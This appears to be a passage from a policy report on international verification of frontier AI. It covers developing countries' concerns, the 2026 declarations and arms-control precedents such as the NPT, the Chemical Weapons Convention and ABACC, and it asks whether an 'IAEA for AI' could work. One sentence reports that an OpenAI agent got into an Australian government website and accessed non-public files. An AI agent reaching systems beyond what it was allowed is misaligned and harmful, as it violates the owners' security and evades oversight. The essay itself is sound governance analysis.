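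Reporting could also expose U.S. secrets, even if no inspector enters a building. Suppose Larkspur declares 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model, and a rival abroad needed 10²⁶ to reach the same capability. The rival learns that a method about 2.6 times as efficient exists, which gives it a reason to look for the method or steal it. Reporting only a range, such as "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶", would reveal less.

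The United States has been tightening protection of its technology in other ways. According to Hindustan Times, on 15 November it and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco that outlines a framework for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. India's signature shows that countries without a leading developer also have technology they want to protect.

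### No voice in the rules

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none. The Global Dialogue was partly meant to correct this. Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised in New Delhi that every country would have a say in the Dialogue. He later said that 111 of the countries at the July session had never before taken part in a discussion of AI governance.

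Governments have been making this complaint for years. The Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies in its 2023 Havana declaration. It also said that states that dominate information technology shouldn't use it to hold back the development of others. China, which works with the group, uses similar language. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include India and China, met in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's chairmanship and called for AI governance centred on the UN.

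African leaders have linked the issue to Africa's history. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" and pointed to Africa's shortage of data infrastructure. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa. Both men still supported international rules. Kabba called for global frameworks to make governance fair, and Mohamud asked for urgent international regulation, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*.

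### No capacity to test

A government gains little from a vote on the rules if it can't tell whether anyone is following them. According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, the World Development Report 2026 counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (reported in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). The World Bank classifies nearly 90 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so the average is between five and six teams per high-income economy and one team for every four low-income economies.

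These teams deal with incidents such as cyberattacks, and a team that can contain a break-in may not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The figures are therefore better evidence of who could cope with an AI incident than of who could verify a developer's test results. The gap in testing is probably at least as wide, because testing frontier models takes computing power and specialists that even some rich countries lack.

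Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India similarly said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance must also ensure access to AI, especially for developing countries, which have the least computing power, talent, data and money.

### Duties that could shut out latecomers

A country with no large developer has no training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to report, so a duty to report them would place no burden on most governments today. They worry that when they try to catch up, someone could turn the reporting threshold into a licensing requirement or a cap on compute.

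The United States came close to imposing such a ceiling in January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office. Its "diffusion framework" let 18 allies buy American AI chips freely and capped exports to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. Companies could get more if they met American security conditions. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 50,000 chips would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if a country used its whole allowance to train one model. Trump's administration dropped the framework in May 2025, and Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that it had put them in "a supposed second tier". He was right that it was insulting, but the episode also showed those countries that successive American administrations could write and cancel such a rule without them.

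Europe could also shut latecomers out. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on accepting the principles in the Paris Call, the declaration he launched in November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A company like Microsoft can easily afford to comply, but a start-up in Nairobi might have to pay for an independent evaluation before it could sell anything in France, unless the rule exempted small models. Compute thresholds normally exempt such models, so developing countries have good reason to want a threshold in any such condition.

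### Risks without benefits

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has asked who should pay if an AI agent hacks a bank in her country, and she thinks the laboratory that built the agent should. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that she also wants any government that buys access to a model to be able to cut it off at once, as a condition of purchase. China's internet regulator objected to a switch inside the country's chips that foreigners might control. Like Mottley, who wants Barbados to have its own switch for a foreign model, it wants its own government to hold the power to turn the system off.

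Australia has had a real case like her hypothetical one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia is rich and has its own testing institute. Most Caribbean states would find it harder to notice such an intrusion, let alone claim compensation.

The other half of the complaint is that these countries may miss the benefits of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the November summit in Barbados that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that spread, but many governments in the region agree with him. Stricter oversight would help them with the intrusions but would not improve their access to AI, and could reduce it if developers responded by withdrawing from small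 markets.

### Support for more oversight

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments and the UN have endorsed four main texts this year.

| Text | Backers | United States and China | Checks on frontier models |
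|---|---|---|---|
| **New Delhi declaration** (February) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Both endorsed it | None; voluntary tools and benchmarks |
| **Call for Control** (September) | 20 states and the European Commission at first; 32 states by November | Neither joined at the launch | Mandatory testing before release; perhaps a body that enables verification |
| **Paris Call** (November) | 6 states and 10 companies at first; 17 or 18 states within two weeks | Neither signed | Independent evaluation, overseen by national authorities |
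| **Bridgetown call** (November) | The hosts, Barbados and the UN | No known commitment from either | Independent evaluation and oversight, within a framework still to be negotiated |

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, goes furthest. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

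The wording leaves open the most important question about that institution, which is whether a body that "enables" verification would send its own inspectors or only certify methods that national institutes then use. The leaders don't mention compute, and Hindustan Times (2026) notes that they haven't specified the capability thresholds either.

The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but no low-income country and no country from Latin America or South Asia. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The Emirates' signature is more informative than most because the country is building very large data centres that could be inspected. But it already accepts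 American conditions to get the chips, so it may think it has little more to lose by signing.

India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France weren't among the first signatories. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian report, lists them without giving reasons, and it would be a mistake to count them as opponents. France convened the Security Council meeting two days later and then wrote its own declaration. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek a single set of global standards. TVC News' *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit* (2025) reports that Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement that year because it wanted more clarity on global governance and national security than the text offered.

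The Paris Call of 9 November puts more of the responsibility on national authorities. According to the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which could hold testing tools and stress-test results. That would help countries without their own testers compare models, although the sensitive findings, which are often the important ones, would stay with developers and their regulators.

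The two official English versions of the declaration differ on verification. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as areas where the participants agree on the need for quick results. The Canadian version has the same list without verification. Neither government has explained the difference, and one of them may have posted an earlier draft. Anyone citing the declaration as support for verification would need to know which version the signatories approved.

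Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Bessent joined the talks, but the United States didn't sign. An objection to international rules is a likely reason, given what Trump and Kratsios have said elsewhere, though joining the talks fits their stated support for dialogue.

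### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. They want a risk framework within a year that would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

In his opening speech, which WAM (2026) summarises, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries to test AI in their own conditions. He doesn't want identical rules everywhere, and most of his requests are compatible with what Kratsios told the Security Council about sharing best practices and building domestic capacity. Washington would probably reject one part, independent oversight of frontier models, since most of those models are American. Mediafax's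 *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, will urge his successor to give the issue special attention.

Funding is the weak point. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, which he described in New Delhi as less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue. Kratsios said at the same summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year, or $3 billion about every day and a half. The hosts' final statement in Bridgetown named no donors. The fund is meant to cover skills, data and affordable computing as well as safety testing, so even if it reaches its target, only part of it would pay for evaluators. Participants discussed sharing AI chips among the countries of a region, which would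 make the money go further, but nobody has committed any chips.

### Fear of inspection, or of having no part in it

The governments of Somalia, Sierra Leone, Barbados, Kenya and South Africa have asked for more international rules, and none of the statements above contains an objection to inspecting frontier developers. At the 2025 Council debate, Panama called for a global framework for transparency and accountability. On this evidence, these states worry much more about being left out of verification than about verification itself.

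These states give up little by supporting verification, however, because inspectors would be visiting other countries' data centres. The positions of India and Brazil are less clear. Both want the UN to have a central role, and both have developers that could one day cross a threshold, but their statements about access and representation don't show whether they would open their own data centres to foreign inspectors. A government can support "verification" in a speech and still refuse to let anyone count its chips, so a negotiator should ask both countries directly whether they would accept a specific inspection.

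Formal membership wouldn't be enough to include the smaller states. Suppose an international agency gives every country one vote but hires its 200 inspectors purely on experience with frontier models. Almost all of them would come from the United States, China, Britain and a few other countries. Kenya would vote on the budget and then receive conclusions that it couldn't check. It was in a similar position in the joint language tests, where it took part without a recorded right to repeat them. Reserving some posts for other regions and training people to fill them would help, but it would take years and require funding.

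The United States would have one of 193 votes in a UN body whose rules applied mostly to American companies, which is roughly what Kratsios objects to when he rejects a global regulator. It would avoid being outvoted if it and China verified each other's declarations. But Barbados would then have to rely on two foreign governments, neither of them obliged to answer it, to find out whether the models its banks use are safe.

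## What arms control inspections show about unequal duties

Governments have already tried both a world body with very unequal members and a pact between rivals who check each other. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts nearly all the inspections on states without nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duties, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites as equals. Unequal duties haven't stopped most states from joining, but some capable members have refused inspectors' later requests for more inspections.

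### Two classes of nuclear state

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA apply safeguards to all its peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

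The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers to admit inspectors, but they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. President Lyndon Johnson made the first such offer in 1967, partly to answer complaints from other industrial countries that inspections would handicap their nuclear companies but not American ones.

In return, the other members were promised that they would have access to peaceful nuclear technology and that all parties would negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. Inspectors check compliance with the ban on new nuclear states, but the promise to negotiate has no deadline and no way to check it.

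In May 2026 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The immediate cause was apparently a passage on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

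Despite its unequal duties, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, and in more than half a century only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The treaty has lasted partly because states that renounced nuclear weapons want assurance that their neighbours have done the same. Inspections provide that assurance whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty disarm.

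India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it banned new arsenals but allowed existing ones to remain. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in 1998, the year of India's second round of tests. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that tested before 1967. Because India first tested in 1974, it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the definition would take a majority of members that included all five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

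India was concerned about its security as well as fairness. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. A treaty with fairer wording that still left China with nuclear weapons would probably not have satisfied India.

India eventually got much of what members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty get, without joining. In July 2005 the United States offered it nuclear cooperation. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, which Squassoni and Fite wrote soon afterwards, described the offer as a reversal of 30 years of policy and warned that it undermined the treaty's basic bargain, in which states give up the bomb in exchange for peaceful technology. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, exempted India. India accepted inspections at the reactors it listed as civilian and kept its military sites closed. Countries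 that had opened all their sites to get the same trade had reason to think they had conceded more than they needed to.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. According to Squassoni and Fite, it decided to join on the assumption that it would take on no safeguards beyond those it already had, could develop peaceful nuclear energy, and could keep and expand its nuclear plants.

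By then the IAEA was already asking states for more information and access. Its inspectors had mostly checked declared material at declared places, and Iraq had exploited this by secretly enriching uranium with three technologies at sites closed to inspectors. North Korea and Romania had also hidden nuclear work (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). In 1997 the agency's members approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare much more and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. About 140 states have since brought it into force, but Brazil and Argentina have not.

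A Brazilian diplomat said in 2004 that an open democracy with a good record didn't need the protocol's extra measures. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil gave a different reason, saying it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Costa, in a University of Brasília dissertation on the years 1995 to 2008, finds that Brazil was by then pursuing technological independence and international status, while Argentina wanted export markets. Many other non-nuclear states accepted the protocol, so inequality alone doesn't explain the refusals. Inequality seems to matter most to countries with advanced plants of their own, because inspectors have more to see there.

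The quarrel over centrifuges began in 2004 at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was about to open an enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high one for bombs. IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant and its equipment covered. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil claimed that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it. Squassoni and Fite wrote that Brazil was protecting an unusual arrangement of magnetic bearings and worried that two hours would be too little time to cover it.

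The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* says Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from. It cites evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge company and other experts had helped Brazil, so inspectors might have recognised a European design. Both explanations are compatible with a peaceful plant, but outsiders could not confirm either while the machines stayed covered.

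In October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept the rest behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA accepted Brazil's proposal the next month. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" and still protect commercial secrets (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the plant's first section but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA planned extra monitoring where the gas entered and left the machines.

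The IAEA could accept this because centrifuges don't consume uranium, so the amount going in should match the amount coming out. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, containing 0.711% uranium-235, or 7.1 kilograms. If 100 kilograms come out at 4% and 900 at 0.345%, they contain 4.0 and 3.1 kilograms of uranium-235, which again total 7.1. If only 90 kilograms of the enriched product came out, Brazil would have to explain the missing ten. Weighing doesn't catch an operator who feeds in undeclared uranium between visits, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and samples.

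Both sides kept their principles by agreeing to measure something else that would settle the same question. Such a substitute is easier to find for uranium than for most things.

### Equal duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its members. This equal duty put the heaviest burden on the strongest states, because Russia and the United States had the largest declared stockpiles and had to destroy them in front of international inspectors. Both finished years late, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

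Each state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons and past production sites within 30 days. Every year it must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. For most of the moderately dangerous chemicals, a plant must report once it handles one tonne a year and can be inspected above ten. For chemicals that ordinary industry makes in bulk, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. Many plants therefore report without ever being inspected. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out about 240 routine industrial inspections in a normal year.

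Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, a host state facing the most intrusive inspections can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. This duty matters more than the permissions, because it means a refusal leads to a search for other evidence, much as happened at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant.

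Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The target can't refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. In almost 30 years, no state appears to have demanded one.

Several things discourage states from requesting an inspection. An accuser that finds nothing looks dishonest, and one that finds something may have to reveal how it knew where to look. The accused state can demand an inspection in return. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them into the site, which may be enough time to clean up. Members can also ask for clarification first, which is less hostile. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but a right that nobody has used for a generation gets harder to use, because the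 first request would look like a grave accusation.

States with the same duties under a treaty don't always carry them out in the same way. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and stops inspectors from taking samples out of the country, though the convention allows neither. Equal duties also didn't stop Syria from cheating. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, gave an incomplete declaration and went on using chemical weapons.

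### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors before they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s and early 1980s, both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes, and outsiders feared that either might build a bomb. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

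*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap 2022) describes how Argentine engineers inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilian engineers inspect Argentine ones through ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency. Each country appoints two of ABACC's four commissioners and pays half of its budget of about $5 million a year. Samples from one country may go to a laboratory in the other. In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check facility designs. Most of its inspectors otherwise work in the nuclear industry, so they understand the plants they inspect. They also know that the other country's engineers will visit their own plants, which gives them a reason to behave well.

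The two countries accepted inspections they had resisted elsewhere, partly because each opened its plants to the neighbour whose bomb it most feared and could inspect that neighbour's plants in return. They also wrote the rules themselves, with no nuclear-armed state in charge. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* argues that this route "preserved fairness and political agency".

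The IAEA also inspects both countries, under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. It has to take ABACC's findings into account, which made the agreement easier to approve, as Marzo (2025) explains. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so an equal arrangement between neighbours helped lead them into a global treaty with unequal duties.

The four-party agreement also gave Argentina and Brazil a reason not to adopt the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognised the agreement as politically equivalent to the protocol, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, had objected that exempting the two countries would undermine the protocol as a global standard. His objection has some merit, because the agreement doesn't give the IAEA the protocol's wider access to look for undeclared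 nuclear work.

Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept strict inspections. Engineers in Argentina and Brazil trusted each other before their presidents did. The two countries were rivals rather than mortal enemies, and neither had nuclear weapons. Dunlap doubts that the model would work where only one side is nuclear-armed, as in Korea.

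### Two agreements that failed

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that neither came from a technical expert.

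The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose that each year 50 tremors look suspicious, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Real inspectors would choose better than chance. But seven inspections would also have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners visit more than twice as many places, some perhaps near military sites.

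The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. It left out underground tests, and both countries later conducted hundreds of them.

Verification proved even harder for biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while it was a member. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

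An inspection can be both too weak and too intrusive. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who note that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector may learn a company's methods and still not know whether anyone there has made a weapon. Politics was another obstacle to the protocol. Some developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological technology, and Western governments refused. Today's dispute over AI chips is very similar.

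### When inspectors bring back intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq often accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In March 1999 the *Washington Post*, relying on American government employees and documents, reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams as cover for three years, placing agents and equipment in them without UNSCOM's knowledge to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

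The eavesdropping doesn't explain all of Iraq's resistance, which began years earlier, in 1991. UNSCOM had also asked governments to help it intercept Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, so inspecting was already hard to distinguish from spying. But the newspaper's report showed that Iraq's standard excuse was partly true. UNSCOM's inspectors left before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and never went back. Governments had lent UNSCOM much of its staff and paid their salaries. UNSCOM's successor employed its own inspectors, which was a clear improvement but came too late.

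Iran makes similar accusations now. It hasn't let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's programme, and has asked the agency to keep its work confidential.

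Gharibabadi offered no evidence about the agency's motives, but his worry applies even if they are good. The IAEA reports to its member states, so an accurate report on a bombed plant would show the United States what its bombs had done. The Associated Press learned of Iran's letter from a confidential IAEA report, which shows that such reports can leak.

The agency's concern is just as real. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency can't confirm that Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material, and that its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

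### Signs that a state is only enduring a regime

North Korea showed most of the warning signs, more or less in order. It joined the NPT in 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within about 18 months, but didn't sign one until 1992. Its first declaration of plutonium didn't match what inspectors measured. In 1993 it refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, then left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

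Each sign can also have a more innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Late or minimal declarations** | North Korea's delay; Syria's incomplete chemical declaration | Poor records or too few staff |
| **Refused or restricted visits** | Brazil in 2004; Iran since June 2025 | Trade secrets; danger from further attacks |
| **Exceptions in national law** | The American president's power to refuse a chemical inspection | The price of getting a treaty through a parliament |
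| **Refusal of new duties** | Brazil and Argentina on the Additional Protocol | Existing checks may be enough |
| **Powers that nobody uses** | Challenge inspections | Routine checks or quiet diplomacy may work |
| **Withdrawal, or talk of it** | North Korea; Iranian members of parliament in November 2026 | Bargaining |

A useful test is whether the state offers inspectors another way to get the information they need. Brazil covered its machines but let inspectors measure the uranium. Iran says it will resume full inspections once conditions permit, but it ties them to its own demands and a definite end to the war, and it hasn't accepted the gradual steps the IAEA suggested. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that some members of Iran's parliament are debating whether to leave the NPT. A threat to leave is serious because the treaty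 lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the IAEA. Belfield (2024) worked out a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety rules, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. A second agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to states whose regulators the agency hadn't certified. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

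Belfield's best argument for comparing chips to nuclear goods is that chip supply is even more concentrated. Many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But making chip supplies conditional would recreate the NPT's two classes. The United States and its allies would train the largest models and control most of the chips, and everyone else would have to qualify for supplies. Cutting off supplies would also be least effective against China, which is building its own chips. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many sites, and both have happened to some degree.

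Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether such an agency should exist. She compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail:

- The IAEA's database of public information collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
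- Under a voluntary scheme, states report more than they have to, or more often. She gives an AI version a middling rating, since developers already publish some safety information but could stop.
- An inventory lists all the nuclear material at a site. The AI version would list a data centre's chips and other hardware. She rates it as hard to achieve, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

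In her examples, measures become less feasible as they require more consent. This is discouraging because the inventory would do the most to verify a declaration. She identifies the IAEA's main strength as comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what others publish, which is also hard to transfer to AI. A public database can contradict a false declaration only if someone is required to make a declaration.

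Some practices from nuclear arms control could carry over to AI sooner. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. This would protect satellite searches for large data centres.

The OPCW has inspected private chemical plants since the 1990s, which weakens the common objection that the comparison fails because private companies develop AI. The American chemical industry helped test inspection methods and supported the convention. But a chemical company can show that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing its recipe, whereas an AI developer may have to let inspectors examine its most valuable secrets, the model and the training method.

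A greater difficulty is that the amount of compute that matters keeps changing. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the 25 kilograms would shrink to about 4 after one year and 0.7 after two. Formal amendments can't keep up with that pace. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added substances to its lists in 2019, 22 years after it took effect.

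AI also has no material like uranium that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in Iran. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency doesn't know where the material is now, but it knows how much to look for. An AI model can be copied without changing the original, so inspectors have no fixed quantity to look for. Chips can't be copied, but counting them, like counting centrifuges, shows a state's capacity rather than how it has used them. At Resende, inspectors could leave the centrifuges covered and measure the uranium going in and coming out. Similar measurements at a data centre would tell inspectors less, because it takes in electricity and gives off heat whether its chips are answering customers or training a forbidden model.

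The leading AI powers have not reached a stable balance. Some nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow worked partly because each could destroy the other and neither expected to escape that threat. Daley warns that AI may offer no such basis for agreement. A government that thinks a short lead could become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning. The NPT worked without parity, but most of the states that accepted a lower status were nowhere near building a bomb. China is only months behind the United States in AI, so it has far less reason to accept a lower status than most of those states did.

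## Choosing terms that states will accept

Drafters of an AI verification agreement have to settle eight matters, from who must report to how a member can leave. Most of these choices shift power between states, and many also affect how much cheating inspectors can catch. Drafters can start with political scientists' research on why people accept some international bodies and resent others.

### What makes an international body legitimate

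*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most read a favourable sentence about an international body, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading anything.

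| What people read about the body | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| It helps democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It works in the open | 0.425 |
| It spreads benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems | 0.368 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Half a point is a meaningful difference, about the gap in average confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But an equal say, which many governments demand, had the smallest effect. In the questions about military conflict, the closest to AI verification, only openness and support for democracy made a significant difference. Openness is difficult for an AI inspectorate because inspectors have to keep secrets, though it could still publish its rules, its budget and the number of visits to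 each country.

Later work by two of the same researchers suggests something similar. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) extended the experiments to seven bodies. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports that information about how a body works and what it achieves has larger effects than information about its powers and goals. The public may therefore accept a strong inspectorate if it works well.

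Officials' views matter more than the public's, because officials negotiate. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 leaders in politics, government, business, the media, research and campaigning. Those who were more satisfied with a body's democracy, effectiveness and fairness generally considered it more legitimate. So did those who thought their country benefited from it, but believing that their country influenced its decisions made no significant difference. These are correlations, and people who already like a body may rate everything about it more highly. If the pattern holds for AI, though, giving states benefits would do more for a body's perceived legitimacy than giving them votes.

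Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, asked more than 900 officials at 35 international bodies how well states would comply under various rules. The officials expected better compliance when all members could take part in decisions and when violators faced material penalties, not just embarrassment. Replacing self-reporting with more intrusive monitoring did not by itself raise their expectations. These were predictions, and a penalty is useless if nobody detects the violation. Still, it is probably a mistake for drafters to use every concession to get stricter inspections while leaving voting and penalties vague.

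In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and it was absent in the two countries with the leading developers, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

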